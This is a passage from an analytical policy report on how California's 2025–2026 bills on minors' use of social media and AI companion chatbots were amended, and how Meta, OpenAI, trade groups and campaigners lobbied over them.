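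Meta, Google and TikTok therefore sued separately, and in August 2026 a judge denied them preliminary injunctions. They had argued that a personalised feed is expression because staff design the system and it tells users that they will find the content interesting. Davila's *Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) rejects this, reasoning that the algorithm doesn't understand the content and only predicts what will keep people engaged. It calls the feed "merely a mirror" of users' perceived interests. Calvert's *A California Showdown Over Platforms’ Expressive Rights* (2026) criticises the ruling for weakening the platforms' rights and minors' ability to find lawful content efficiently. The companies have appealed, but the judge refused to suspend the rules in the meantime, according to MLex's *Meta, Google, Tiktok lose bid to block California social media law* (2026).

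The ruling may not apply to companion chatbots in the same way. A chatbot composes its own sentences, which look more like speech than a feed's arrangement of other people's posts. But no employee chooses those sentences. In May 2025 the judge in Megan Garcia's suit against Character.AI declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech. Time limits, break reminders and restrictions on memory are probably easier to defend than rules about what a chatbot may discuss.

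### A design rule that critics call a ban

California's AB 1709 began in 2026 as a copy of Australia's ban. It would have banned under-16s from holding accounts and identified them by the device signal from AB 1043, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 1709 (Lowenthal)*. An earlier analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1709 (Lowenthal)* (2026), cited Australia's 4.7 million closed accounts in its opening paragraph, although the evidence that most children had kept their accounts was already available.

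The bill changed under pressure from a privacy group, the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC). In June, EPIC (2026) offered to support the bill if legislators dropped the ban, and sent them proposed wording. It argued that social media hosts vast amounts of information that young people have a constitutional right to see. Legislators rewrote the bill so that platforms could keep under-16s as users but could not offer them "addictive features", such as endless scrolling, autoplay and recommendations. A dated request followed by a matching amendment is the clearest evidence of influence, and this request came from a campaign group instead of a company.

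The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), which defends free speech and privacy online, thinks the rewrite changed very little. In July it argued that a platform could let a child keep an account only by removing these features from it, so the bill still denied access. In *A.B. 1709* (2026), a letter asking the governor for a veto, EFF said the bill functioned "as a ban". The Trevor Project, a charity that supports LGBTQ young people, and LGBT Tech had joined EFF in opposing the original ban, and the coalition also objected to the burden on adults' speech. EPIC (2026) disagreed with EFF about the final text, congratulating the legislature on regulating design instead of banning access.

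Newsom signed the bill on 10 September 2026, and it takes effect in January 2027. Meta, Google and TikTok sued in early November. In its complaint, Meta accuses the state of making itself "the editor, curator, and controller of online speech" (quoted in Lecher, 2026, *California’s new teen social media law challenged in court*).

Meta's suit is hard to explain by compliance costs alone. The legislature passed AB 1709 a week after Meta agreed to pay up to $18 billion to settle claims by California and 28 other states that it had designed its products to addict children. KALW's *California lawmakers vote to restrict social media features for kids* (2026) reports that Meta promised in that settlement to make similar changes to its features. According to the theory of raising rivals' costs, Meta should have welcomed a law that imposed the same changes on TikTok and YouTube. It may have objected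 because the law goes further than the settlement, or because a victory for California would encourage other states. Meta publicly defended personalisation as the way it finds age-appropriate content for teenagers, according to ABC News' *California governor signs laws aimed at protecting kids* (2026).

Whether AB 1709 amounts to a ban depends on the product. Teenagers use Snapchat largely to message friends, and they could still do that without recommendations or autoplay. YouTube would still be useful to someone who searches for a video. TikTok consists mostly of a recommended feed, so removing the feed would make it almost a different app. Similarly, a rule against simulated romance in companion chatbots would have little effect on a homework assistant but a large effect on an app that sells an artificial partner.

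## California 2025: one bill vetoed, a milder one signed

California's legislature passed two bills on AI companions in 2025, amid a dispute over when a design rule becomes a ban. AB 1064, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would have kept children from using companion chatbots capable of certain kinds of harm. SB 243, by Senator Steve Padilla, let children keep using companion chatbots but required warnings and a suicide protocol. In October, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed AB 1064 because it could amount to a "total ban" and signed SB 243, which legislators had weakened the month before.

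### A ban with a condition

AB 1064 began as something quite different. According to CalMatters' *AB 1064*, which tracks the bill's versions, it first proposed a state board to sort AI products for children by risk. Legislators replaced the board with a ban on certain products, including some that collected children's biometric data, and later narrowed the bill to companion chatbots alone. The final text prohibited companies from offering one to anyone under 18 unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of six kinds of behaviour. The California Legislature's *Governor's Veto* (2025), a staff analysis of the bill, lists them:

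- encouraging self-harm, violence, drinking, drug use or disordered eating;
- offering therapy without a licensed professional's supervision, or discouraging the child from getting help;
- encouraging the child to harm others or break the law;
- engaging in erotic or sexually explicit interactions;
- putting the user's beliefs or wishes ahead of the facts or the child's safety;
- pursuing engagement at the expense of the other five rules.

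This is a conditional ban, because a company may not let any child use its chatbot until the chatbot meets the condition. The condition concerns what the chatbot could do, however carefully the company built it. SB 243 requires only "reasonable measures" against sexual content, so a company can comply even if its measures sometimes fail.

Suppose a chatbot has two million conversations with minors a day and encourages disordered eating in one of every million (both figures are invented). The company can expect two failures a day, so it would struggle to argue that the chatbot was not foreseeably capable of them. A court might have read "foreseeably" more leniently, to cover only failures that a company should have anticipated. But that reading would have penalised thorough testing, since a company that found a rare failure in its tests could no longer call it unforeseeable.

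AB 1064 would have covered a general assistant only if it met the bill's definition of a companion. The definition, borrowed from New York's law, required that a chatbot do all of the following: remember the user, ask unprompted questions about emotions and keep up a dialogue on personal matters. According to the staff analysis, the version of ChatGPT that Adam Raine used met this definition. A coalition led by the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), which represents large technology companies, said companies might have to bar everyone under 18 from general-purpose models. The coalition asked what a chatbot should tell a seven-year-old who asks whether Santa is real, since a kind answer would put the child's beliefs ahead of the facts.

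The Santa example exposes a flaw in the fifth rule, but CCIA overstated the bill's reach. After the veto, it described the bill as a prohibition on any AI system "that would benefit children". A company could have taken its assistant outside the definition by stopping it from asking minors unprompted questions about their feelings. An AI tutor could still have remembered which sums a pupil found hard.

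In June, CCIA (2025) also objected to AB 1064 on constitutional grounds, comparing it to California's restrictions on violent video games for minors, which the Supreme Court had struck down in 2011.

The industry called AB 1064 a ban, but so had the bill's sponsor, Common Sense Media (2025), which announced in June that the bill "would ban AI companions for minors". By September, the bill's supporters were calling its provisions "clear guardrails" in Common Sense Media's *Kids’ Online Safety and Consumer Groups Urge Senate Passage of AB 1064* (2025).

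### What SB 243 lost in September

SB 243 lost most of its stricter duties on 4 September 2025, a week before the final votes.

| | AB 1064 (vetoed) | SB 243 in July | SB 243 as signed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors' access | Only to chatbots "not foreseeably capable" of the listed harms | Allowed | Allowed |
| Notice that the chatbot is artificial | No rule | To everyone, at the start and every three hours | To known minors, with reminders every three hours; to others only if they could be misled |
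| Encouraging heavier use | Not at the expense of the safety rules | Reasonable steps to prevent it | No rule |
| Sexual content | No erotic or explicit interactions | No rule | Reasonable measures, for known minors |
| Independent audits | No | Yes, with a public summary | No |
| Annual reports | No | Suicidal thoughts raised by users or by the chatbot | Crisis referrals and safety protocols, from July 2027 |
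| Who may sue | Harmed children or their parents; attorney general | Anyone injured | Anyone injured |

The California Legislature's *Senate Third Reading* (2025), a staff analysis of the amended bill, says self-reporting replaced the audits. Only the annual reports were delayed. Most other duties began on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Bass, Berry & Sims.

The reports will also be less informative than those Padilla first proposed, which would have counted how often users expressed suicidal thoughts and how often the chatbot raised the subject itself. Companies will instead report how often they referred someone to a crisis service. A low number could mean that few users were suicidal, or that the chatbot missed most of those who were.

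Campaigners at the Tech Oversight Project objected to the new exemptions for video games and for smart speakers such as Amazon's Alexa. Both exemptions are fairly narrow. The one for speakers excludes any that sustain a relationship with the user, so fewer speakers will qualify as their memory and conversation improve.

The September amendments did add one protection, a rule on sexual content, but it has a large gap. The enacted text in CalMatters' *SB 243* covers both sexually explicit images and statements that tell a minor to engage in sexual conduct. Written erotic role-play that included neither would arguably be lawful, whereas AB 1064 would have covered sexualised written exchanges like those Sewell Setzer had with Character.AI.

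Many of the cuts legislators made were ones the industry had requested. In July, a coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, another technology trade group, called the notice, reporting and audit requirements too onerous, according to the California Assembly Judiciary Committee. Legislators then relaxed the notice and reporting requirements and removed the audit requirement. The coalition did not get a definition that excluded general assistants, or enforcement by the attorney general alone.

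Some criticism also came from outside the companies. EFF had argued that the rule against encouraging heavier use violated the First Amendment, and the committee's staff doubted whether the state could make companies report how often suicide came up. Neither objection explains why the audits were dropped. In *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills*, Lima-Strong (2025) cites two people briefed on the talks who said that Padilla had consulted Newsom's office on the amendments. That is closer to Smith and Yandle's coordinated mode, in which politicians broker the deal, than to companies dictating the text.

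### Campaigners withdraw and trade groups soften

The Tech Oversight Project had called SB 243 a "meaningful baseline" in June, in *Conservative Opposition to AI Moratorium Emerges, CA Advances Chatbot Bill*. Days before the final vote, the group withdrew its support, as did Common Sense Media and the state branch of the American Academy of Pediatrics. The pediatricians warned that without the audits and other protections it had lost, the bill risked becoming "an empty gesture" that misled parents into thinking their children were safe. All three groups continued to support AB 1064, which also gained the support of Attorney General Rob Bonta and the California Catholic Conference, according to Common Sense Media's *AI Chatbot Bill on Gov. Newsom’s Desk Receives New Wave of Support*.

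Some campaigners still supported SB 243. In a press release from Senator Padilla's office, the Transparency Coalition, which campaigns for AI regulation, called the bill "an important first step".

Some of the industry warmed to the bill. A CCIA policy manager told Lima-Strong that it had become "more of a reasonable and tailored approach" than AB 1064. The head of the Chamber of Progress, a trade group whose funders include Google, Apple and Amazon, called it "practical, targeted, and workable". All three companies make smart speakers, so the new exemption may have helped.

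It is hard to tell how far CCIA's position moved. The Senate floor analysis still listed it as an opponent on 10 September. That list may have been out of date, because the same document quotes EFF's attack on a rule that legislators had already deleted. But CCIA had a tactical reason to praise SB 243, since Newsom could veto AB 1064 more easily if he had another chatbot bill to sign.

Concessions on AB 1064 achieved much less. In August CCIA (2025) thanked legislators for improving the bill and went on opposing it.

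The contrast suggests that companies care about a definition mainly when expensive duties depend on it. SB 243 covers any chatbot capable of meeting a user's social needs, which is broader than AB 1064's three-part test, yet CCIA found SB 243 easier to accept. The private right of action did not decide CCIA's position either. SB 243 gives that right only to people who have suffered an actual injury, and the families of Setzer and Raine had already sued without it.

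TechNet opposed both bills to the end. Its members include Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic (Lima-Strong, 2025, *Newsom Sides with Tech Lobby in AI Companion Standoff*), so large companies did not simply welcome SB 243 as a burden on smaller rivals. TechNet's resistance to audits also counts against the prediction that large companies would readily accept them.

### Lobbying and advertising

Lima-Strong collected the trade groups' and campaigners' figures from state filings for the first half of 2025. The totals for Google and Meta come from Daily Journal's *Tech lobbying surge may signal momentum for AI rules* (2026) and cover all of 2025.

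| Organisation | Period | Reported lobbying in California |
|---|---|---|
| Chamber of Progress | January–June 2025 | Nearly $200,000 |
| TechNet | January–June 2025 | Nearly $200,000 |
| CCIA | January–June 2025 | $60,000 |
| American Innovators Network | January–June 2025 | $40,000 |
| Common Sense Media | January–June 2025 | Over $94,000 |
| Tech Oversight California | January–June 2025 | $1,500 |
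| Google | All of 2025 | Over $3 million |
| Meta | All of 2025 | Nearly $5 million |

In the first half of the year, the four industry groups together spent about five times as much as the two campaign groups. But each total covers many bills and isn't broken down by bill, as LAist's *Lobbying activity this past summer cost a record-breaking $168 million* (2024) explains.

The lobbying filings for July to September, when legislators rewrote SB 243, came out later in the autumn. Google's and Meta's lobbying spending rose sharply in the second half of the year, and both listed AB 1064 among the bills they lobbied on. Meta spent only $219,800 in the first half, according to ArcaMax (2025). CalMatters reports that Meta spent at least $4.6 million over the whole year, its most since it began lobbying the state in 2010, which would leave about $4.4 million for the second half.

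A general rush at the end of the session probably does not explain the jump. Payments to California lobbying firms from all industries rose just 1% from the second quarter to the third, to $91 million, according to Capitol Weekly (2025), though these figures exclude companies' own lobbyists. But the whole increase cannot be attributed to AB 1064, because Meta also had a stake in that year's bills on device age signals and social media warning labels.

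Campaigners claimed more than the lobbying filings can support. Common Sense Media's *Big Tech Lobby Kills Critical Kids’ AI Safety Legislation* (2025) blamed the veto on a "multimillion-dollar pressure campaign". Bauer-Kahan said social media companies had spent over $1 million on new lobbyists in the last week of the session. Google and Meta did spend millions on lobbying, but the share spent on this bill is unknown.

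Meta also spent far less on lobbying than on political contributions. It spent nearly $30 million on California politics in 2025, including more than $25 million in contributions to committees, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026). This spending gave politicians a reason to consider Meta's wishes on any bill.

### The start-up investors' coalition

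The American Innovators Network, a new coalition led by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up incubator Y Combinator, opposed both bills. In three months it spent over $50,000 on more than 90 Facebook and Instagram advertisements about California politics. More than two dozen of them attacked AB 1064, which the network said would "hurt classrooms". TechNet spent about $10,000 on advertisements with a similar message about teachers and students.

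In private letters asking Newsom for vetoes, the network gave different reasons. It warned that AB 1064 would create "sweeping liability" and that SB 243 would invite speculative lawsuits, which would discourage investment and which small companies could not easily afford. The public campaign resembles Smith and Yandle's covert mode, because investors made a moral case about children's education while their letters focused on legal and financial risk.

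The network's backers had past or current interests in companion products. Andreessen Horowitz led the 2023 funding round that valued Character.AI at $1 billion, but Google's licensing deal the following year reportedly bought out the company's investors. Andreessen Horowitz had also invested in xAI, which added flirtatious companions to Grok in July 2025. The firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen sat on Meta's board. Y Combinator had backed the company behind Replika in 2015, before Replika existed.

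These interests are probably not the main reason for the network's opposition. CalMatters' *American Innovators Network (AIN)* lists other bills it opposed, on copyright in AI training data and on automated decisions, as well as further bills on AI companions in 2026. An investor with stakes in many AI start-ups has reason to resist any new liability. But the network's complaint about SB 243 fits the theory of raising rivals' costs, since the law has no exemption for small operators and lawsuits threaten them most.

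### Newsom's veto and Padilla's compromise

In his veto message, Newsom called the conduct that AB 1064 targeted "abhorrent". But he wrote that the bill's restrictions were so broad that it "may unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors' use of conversational AI, and that teenagers had to learn to use such tools safely.

Newsom was predicting how companies would react, and his reasoning closely followed CCIA's. The prediction was plausible for specialist companion apps. Later that month Character.AI, under pressure from lawsuits, announced that it would end open-ended chats for minors, though no law required it to. Newsom's case was weaker for general assistants, because their makers could have removed the features that brought them under the definition.

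The message also overstated SB 243. Newsom wrote that the law would "prevent chatbots from producing sexually explicit material" for younger users, but it requires only reasonable measures against some of that material. He did not have to choose between the bills, since Padilla and Bauer-Kahan supported each other's and wanted him to sign both.

AB 1064 had passed the Senate by 31 votes to 6 and the Assembly by 60 to 8, more than the two-thirds needed in each house to override a veto. But Californian legislators almost never override vetoes, and in January 2026 they dropped the matter without a vote. Lobbyists therefore had more to gain from winning over the governor than from winning a few extra votes in the legislature.

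Padilla defended his compromise on similar grounds. He told Lima-Strong that he wanted the strongest possible protections, but a bill protects nobody unless the legislature passes it and the governor signs it. The legislature was hardly an obstacle, since two Assembly committees had passed the stricter July version of SB 243 by 11 votes to 1 and 9 to 1. His defence therefore depends on whether Newsom would have vetoed that version. Newsom never said publicly that he would have, though his veto of AB 1064 makes it easier to believe.

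The compromise meant that a suicide protocol took effect within four months, when another year of negotiation might have produced nothing better. But in January 2026 Padilla was already promoting a bill to strengthen the law, according to a Senate Judiciary Committee analysis. MultiState's *California's AI Chatbot Battle Moves to the Ballot Box* reports that Common Sense Media acted sooner, filing a ballot measure with much of AB 1064's language a week after the veto.

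## California 2026: OpenAI, Common Sense Media and Adam's Law

OpenAI's lobbyists had opposed Common Sense Media's bill, AB 1064, in 2025, but in January 2026 the two organisations agreed to campaign together for a ballot measure on children and chatbots. Other child-safety groups objected, and the campaign stopped. The legislature then wrote its own bill, SB 1119, while OpenAI and other AI companies negotiated over the details. Newsom signed it as Adam's Law on 10 September. It restricts romance, flattery and long sessions much more tightly than SB 243, but over the summer legislators had weakened its audits and narrowed families' right to sue.

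### Two ballot measures become one

Common Sense Media filed its measure soon after the 2025 veto, and OpenAI filed a competing one. According to CalMatters (2026), OpenAI's measure mostly restated existing law, while Common Sense Media's would have banned some AI products for children. Under both texts, the measure with more "yes" votes would win. If 60% of voters had approved OpenAI's measure and 55% had approved Common Sense Media's, both would have had majorities, but only OpenAI's milder rules would have become law. A company can use a rival measure to defeat stricter rules without persuading anyone to vote against them.

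On 9 January 2026 the two sides announced a single measure, the Parents & Kids Safe AI Act. Axios' *OpenAI and kids' safety advocates team up on California ballot measure* (2026) reports that it would have required age assurance and banned targeted advertising to children. It also included parental controls and yearly independent audits. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global affairs chief, explained the alliance in terms of credibility, which is what Yandle's Baptists supply. In KQED's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media Partner on New Kids AI Safety Ballot*, he said Common Sense Media had credibility with voters, lawmakers and parents, and that trust mattered for the company's "societal license to be able to operate".

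In the merger, Common Sense Media gave up a ban on phones in schools and a provision that would have let parents and children sue major AI companies, according to a news report that MEXC republished. OpenAI already faced several suits over suicides and delusions by then. In return for these concessions, the group avoided an expensive fight with OpenAI and got OpenAI's money for the campaign. Common Sense Media's founder, James Steyer, told KQED that he would use whatever strategy got safety rules passed. He also claimed authorship of the merged text in a Common Sense Media statement, saying, "We wrote this initiative to protect kids".

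EPIC (2026) joined child-safety and technology groups in a letter asking OpenAI to withdraw the measure. The groups argued that its protections were too narrow, that it limited families' ability to sue, and that companies responsible for harm should not write their own rules. Children Now, an advocacy group, later told legislators that the measure contained "numerous loopholes".

The measure would also have been difficult to strengthen later. A critic quoted by LAist pointed out that any change would need a two-thirds vote of the legislature, even if new dangers appeared within a year or two. Senator Padilla objected to putting the rules into the state constitution. CalMatters reported that the measure would do this, but Ballotpedia's *OpenAI and Common Sense Media announce joint California ballot initiative* describes it as a change to state law. Either way, OpenAI would have gained some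 protection against stricter rules by helping to write the first ones.

The campaign went on hold after Common Sense Media met opposing groups in February, according to Wikiwand's *Parents & Kids Safe AI Coalition*. The measure was already on hold when EPIC and its allies sent their letter in March asking for its full withdrawal, presumably because OpenAI could still have revived it.

### What OpenAI paid for

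OpenAI's funding went to the Parents and Kids Safe AI Coalition. OpenAI's *Statement of Members* (2026), a state campaign-finance form, identifies the company as a sponsor of the coalition. Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, signed the form on 8 January, the day before the merger announcement. The form is meant to show who owns a company that gives money to campaigns, so it confirms OpenAI's connection to the coalition but doesn't show how much the campaign cost.

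The best-known figure for OpenAI's funding is $10 million, which IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Pledged $10 Million in Secret Funding* attributes to the Wall Street Journal. The article also says OpenAI was reportedly the coalition's only funder. The report republished by MEXC cites two people who said the company planned to spend at least that much to get the measure on the ballot. Both reports describe what OpenAI intended to spend, and the campaign stopped before the measure reached the ballot, so OpenAI may have spent much less.

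In March the coalition asked child-safety groups to endorse a list of policy priorities, and some did not know that OpenAI was funding the coalition. Futurism's *Open Secrets*, which relays an investigation by the San Francisco Standard, calls the coalition a front group that lawyers working for OpenAI founded. At least two groups left after learning about the money. Gizmodo's *Group Pushing Age Verification Requirements for AI* quotes the leader of a nonprofit involved with the coalition, who described "a very grimy feeling". The groups could have found OpenAI's name in state records, but they had little reason to look if the invitation did not mention the company.

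OpenAI's partnership with Common Sense Media was public, and each side said what it wanted from the other, which fits Smith and Yandle's cooperative mode. The coalition's approach to smaller groups was closer to the covert mode, since OpenAI was making the moral case through an organisation that appeared independent. The reports describe money going to the coalition but do not show that OpenAI paid Common Sense Media for its support.

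### From the ballot to the legislature

Padilla's SB 1119 and AB 2023, a parallel bill by Assemblymembers Buffy Wicks and Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, covered the same subject. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, both bills "seek to build on the framework proposed in the initiative", including its age checks, risk assessments and audits. OpenAI and Common Sense Media therefore influenced the agenda even though their measure never reached the ballot. But the legislature restored a right for families to sue, which the merger had removed.

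Some of the bill's opponents thought it was too weak. The Senate floor analysis from May lists the Children's Advocacy Institute and Parent Collective as opponents alongside the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, although the two pairs wanted opposite changes. The Institute argued that no law could protect children adequately without stopping companies from manipulating them emotionally. By June, the Institute and Parent Collective had moved to "support if amended" and wanted stronger provisions from a New York bill.

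The June and July committee lists include OpenAI as neither a supporter nor an opponent. TechNet, which has OpenAI as a member, opposed the bill unless legislators changed it. *California's new 'Adam's Law' on chatbots shows OpenAI's strategy shift* (Forlini, 2026) reported that O'Leary was meanwhile negotiating with the bill's three authors. One person familiar with the talks described "moments of intense negotiation" but could not disclose which points caused them. An OpenAI spokesperson said that Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon were "equally involved".

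This was a sharp change of strategy for OpenAI. A year earlier, it had argued that state AI laws would cause confusion and heavy compliance costs, and Lehane had signalled support for a federal moratorium on them. Now OpenAI hoped California would set a standard, and O'Leary wrote after the bill passed that it would "set the standard for AI youth safety moving forward". A company that expects many states to legislate may prefer to help write the first detailed law, especially if other states are likely to copy it.

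OpenAI publicly endorsed the bill late, in a letter of support to Newsom, *Senate Bill 1119* (2026), dated 28 August, the Friday legislators made their last amendments. The legislature passed the bill the following Monday, by 39 votes to 0 in the Senate and 64 to 4 in the Assembly, according to the California State Senate's press release *A Victory for Children*. In that release, Adam Raine's parents called the bill "a serious and much needed step forward".

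### What changed after June

The table compares the bill as two Assembly committees described it in June with the signed text on GovBuddy. The Judiciary Committee heard the bill on 16 June, and the privacy committee analyzed a version from 25 June.

| Provision | Bill in June | Law as signed |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessments | Every year | Before release of a new or substantially modified chatbot |
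| Audits | Every year, by auditors certified by the attorney general | First by January 2029, then usually every two years; no certification |
| Small companies | No exemption from audits | No audits before 2032 if revenue is under $500 million |
| Access to audits | Attorney general gets full reports; researchers may get data | Attorney general gets summaries, and full reports for cause; no access for researchers |
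| Warning parents | Within 12 hours of a substantial risk, if accounts are linked | As soon as practicable after an imminent threat of self-harm, or a direct link to a crisis line instead |
| Default time limits | One hour per conversation, two hours a day | One hour per session, two hours a day |
| Default memory | Off, with chats deleted within 48 hours | Off, but with an exception for ages 16 and 17 |
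| Default notifications | Off at night and in school hours | Off at all times |
| Simulated romance, emotional reliance | No specific rule | Reasonable measures to prevent both |
| Flattery | No "excessively sycophantic" replies | Reasonable measures against excessive praise |
| Advertisements in chats | Banned | Allowed if labelled and not based on a profile of the child |
| Families' right to sue | For actual harm from any violation, including punitive damages | For actual harm from five groups of violations; punitive damages not mentioned |

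The industry won many of the changes it had asked for. The Chamber of Commerce's coalition had called annual risk assessments too prescriptive, objected to letting the attorney general define the audits, and criticised the punitive damages. Legislators changed all three. The coalition had also complained that "excessively sycophantic" was subjective and asked for a list of specific, identifiable conduct. The final law has such a list, though companies may still argue over how much praise is "disproportionate to the context".

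Other groups had asked for some of the same changes. Oakland Privacy, which wanted a stronger bill overall, had recommended audits every two years instead of every year. The state's accountants wanted the bill to exempt them from the attorney general's auditing rules and to require independence, competence and recognised standards. Legislators dropped the state certification and included those requirements. The law contains two versions of the audit section, and a separate bill on AI auditors, AB 1405, determines which one applies. Both versions require audits every two years, with the same exemption for smaller companies.

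Campaigners gained most from the new rules on emotional manipulation, though they got only part of what they wanted. The June bill barred chatbots from claiming to be human or conscious, but it had no specific rule on romance or emotional reliance. A teachers' union asked for a clear ban on simulating "emotional intimacy, affection, or friendship" with children. The privacy committee's staff suggested responding to such requests by aligning the bill with New York's. The final law requires companies to take reasonable measures to stop their chatbots from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming a special relationship or encouraging the child to rely on them for emotional support. It does not ban simulated friendship as such.

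The new rules cover more than SB 243 did. Written erotic role-play, which SB 243 arguably allowed, would often break the rule on romantic interest. But companies only have to take "reasonable measures", a much looser standard than the one in AB 1064.

Legislators kept the time limits even though TechNet called them a "one-size-fits-all approach". The limits apply to all of a company's companion chatbots combined, and only a parent with a linked account can change them. A teenager who has used up two hours on one company's chatbots can still switch to a competitor's. The notification setting is the only default that became clearly stricter. TechNet had objected to turning notifications off for part of the day, and legislators turned them off entirely.

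The rules on memory became more permissive for older teenagers. A chatbot's use of past conversations in new ones is still off by default, but for users aged 16 and 17 a company may turn it on by default if it has effective safeguards against the chatbot becoming less safe over time. The company may also store conversations for these users to resume, as long as it does not use the conversations to build lasting profiles. OpenAI's letter called memory "integral" to its product for teenagers. That explains why the company welcomed the exception, but other AI companies also wanted to keep memory, and the letter came too late to show who asked for the change.

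The duty to warn parents became much weaker. Under the signed text, a company that finds a credible and imminent threat of self-harm may either notify a linked parent or give the child a streamlined way to reach a crisis line. It must notify a parent, where practicable, only if it knows that the child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of the conversations. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*, wrote instead that companies must alert parents if a chatbot detects a threat of self-harm. The law already excuses companies from notifying a parent when a warning could endanger a child who is afraid of a violent parent, so protecting such children did not require giving companies a choice in every other case.

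The change on advertising has received less attention. Advertisers cannot use a child's past chats, but a company may show a labelled advertisement based on interests the child expresses during the current session. If a 15-year-old asks for help choosing running shoes, the chatbot could show a shoe advertisement. This exception is valuable to ad-funded apps and to OpenAI, which had begun selling advertisements in ChatGPT.

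### The right to sue and Altman's approach to Newsom

Under the June bill, children could sue over any violation that caused them actual harm. The signed law restricts these suits to violations of the rules on crisis response, general safeguards, default settings, notices that the chatbot is artificial, and harmful replies. The rules on replies also cover unlawful advertising during chats. Adam's Law does not let families sue over a skipped audit, a failure to check a child's age or the sale of a child's personal information. Financial harm must exceed $1,000, and emotional harm must amount to serious distress.

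Politico reported that on 28 August legislators narrowed the right to sue, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had tried to speak with Newsom that week to influence the legislation. Gizmodo, relaying the report, added that OpenAI would not comment on the record and that a person familiar with the matter denied that the two men had spoken directly. It was unclear whether Altman had played any part in the amendments.

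OpenAI had an obvious interest in fewer lawsuits, and its chief executive reportedly tried to intervene shortly before the change. But the Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the American Innovators Network had pressed legislators for months, and both trade groups had specifically criticised the bill's liability rules. Newsom's staff or the bill's authors could also have made the change to secure his signature. The evidence shows what OpenAI wanted but not that it caused the amendment, so it does not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture.

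The loss of punitive damages may matter less than it appears, because Adam's Law preserves families' rights under other laws. They can still seek punitive damages in ordinary negligence or product-liability suits, like the one the Raines had already brought. The law may even help families with such suits by requiring a company to preserve the relevant records for at least three years after it learns that a child has died or seriously self-harmed because of conversations with its chatbot.

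### What happened to SB 243's $1,000 minimum

TechNet complained that SB 1119 and SB 243 would impose two sets of rules for the same situations. For example, SB 243 required a reminder to minors every three hours that the chatbot was artificial, while SB 1119 required a similar notice "periodically". The privacy committee's staff suggested aligning the two laws. Legislators did so by deleting SB 243's special rules for minors and putting replacements in a new chapter of the state code.

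The move mattered because SB 243's minimum damages of $1,000 per violation apply only to that law's chapter. The minimum still covers the suicide protocol and the duty to tell users they are talking to a machine when they might otherwise be misled. It no longer covers the rules for minors, such as break reminders and measures against sexually explicit content. Families who sue over the replacement rules in Adam's Law can recover their actual damages and legal costs and obtain court orders, but they have no guaranteed minimum.

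If a company failed to send five required notices to each of 1,000 children, SB 243 would have entitled each child who could show an injury to at least $5,000, or $5 million in total if all of them could. Under Adam's Law, each child would have to prove how much harm the missing notices did. That would be very difficult unless something serious had happened, so lawyers would have little reason to take most of these cases.

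SB 243 relied on suits by injured people, but enforcement of Adam's Law will depend more on whether public prosecutors choose to act. They can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one. In the example, the maximum for negligence would be $25 million if a court counted every missing notice separately. The June bill counted each missed notice as a separate violation, but the Chamber of Commerce's coalition objected, and the final text omits this provision.

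The deletion also appears to have created a six-month gap in the rules for minors. Adam's Law sets no separate date for removing SB 243's rules for minors, so they should end when Adam's Law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the replacements don't start until 1 July. Unless legislators fix this, companies will have no duty under either law between those dates to send minors break reminders or take special measures against sexual content. The suicide protocol will remain in force. The record contains no evidence that anyone wanted this gap, and it may be a drafting mistake.

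### Who benefits from the audit exemption

An operator with less than $500 million in revenue in the previous year does not need an audit before 2032. The exemption covers the main specialist apps, Character.AI, Chai and Replika, none of which earns more than about $100 million a year. OpenAI, Google and Meta are far above the threshold.

If an audit cost $2 million every two years (an invented figure), the annual cost of $1 million would be 1% of Chai's revenue and 3–4% of Replika's, but only 0.002% of OpenAI's. The exemption therefore removes the part of the law most likely to burden small companies more than large ones. The American Innovators Network, the start-up investors' coalition, had complained about this burden in June, arguing that large platforms could afford auditors in a small and expensive market, while most start-ups could not.

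The exemption is evidence against the idea that large companies supported the law mainly to burden small ones. If OpenAI had wanted audits for that purpose, it would have had reason to oppose an exemption for almost every specialist competitor. In its letter, OpenAI praised the audits and did not object to the exemption. It may have objected in private, but it endorsed the final bill. The exemption fits Stigler's observation that small firms have more weight in politics than in the market.

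This relief may leave the public less protected. Makers of specialist apps sell the long, intimate conversations that worried legislators most, yet they can avoid an independent audit until three years after larger companies must have their first. They still have to assess risks and follow the design rules. The law also does not specify whether a parent company's revenue counts towards the threshold, so a large company might try to avoid audits by offering a companion app through a small subsidiary.

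Start-ups could face a greater disadvantage from 2032. Existing companies will then need audits at intervals, but a new company will need one before it first releases a chatbot to the public. A start-up would therefore have to pay for an audit before earning anything from the product. This requirement resembles the premarket review that protected established cigarettes, but it is much milder because the company chooses its own auditor and doesn't need a regulator's permission.

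The other rules also affect specialist companion apps more than general assistants. A two-hour daily limit matters little if most teenagers use a chatbot for homework, but it matters a great deal to an app like Character.AI, whose users spent an average of two hours a day on it. The rules on romance and emotional reliance also require less change from OpenAI than from these apps, because it had already barred romantic language in ChatGPT for Teens. OpenAI could therefore gain from these rules even though small companies escape the audits.

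A company can avoid nearly all these costs by excluding children. According to Forlini, Anthropic negotiated an exemption from the bill on the ground that it does not allow users under 18. The final text exempts every operator that bars minors, and these operators can check ages mainly through the device signal created by AB 1043. For a specialist app that earns little from teenagers, barring them will often be cheaper than building parental controls and changing how the chatbot talks. Newsom vetoed AB 1064 because it might have led companies to shut minors out, but the law he signed gives some companies a financial reason to do so.

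## Google and the similar chatbot bills in several states

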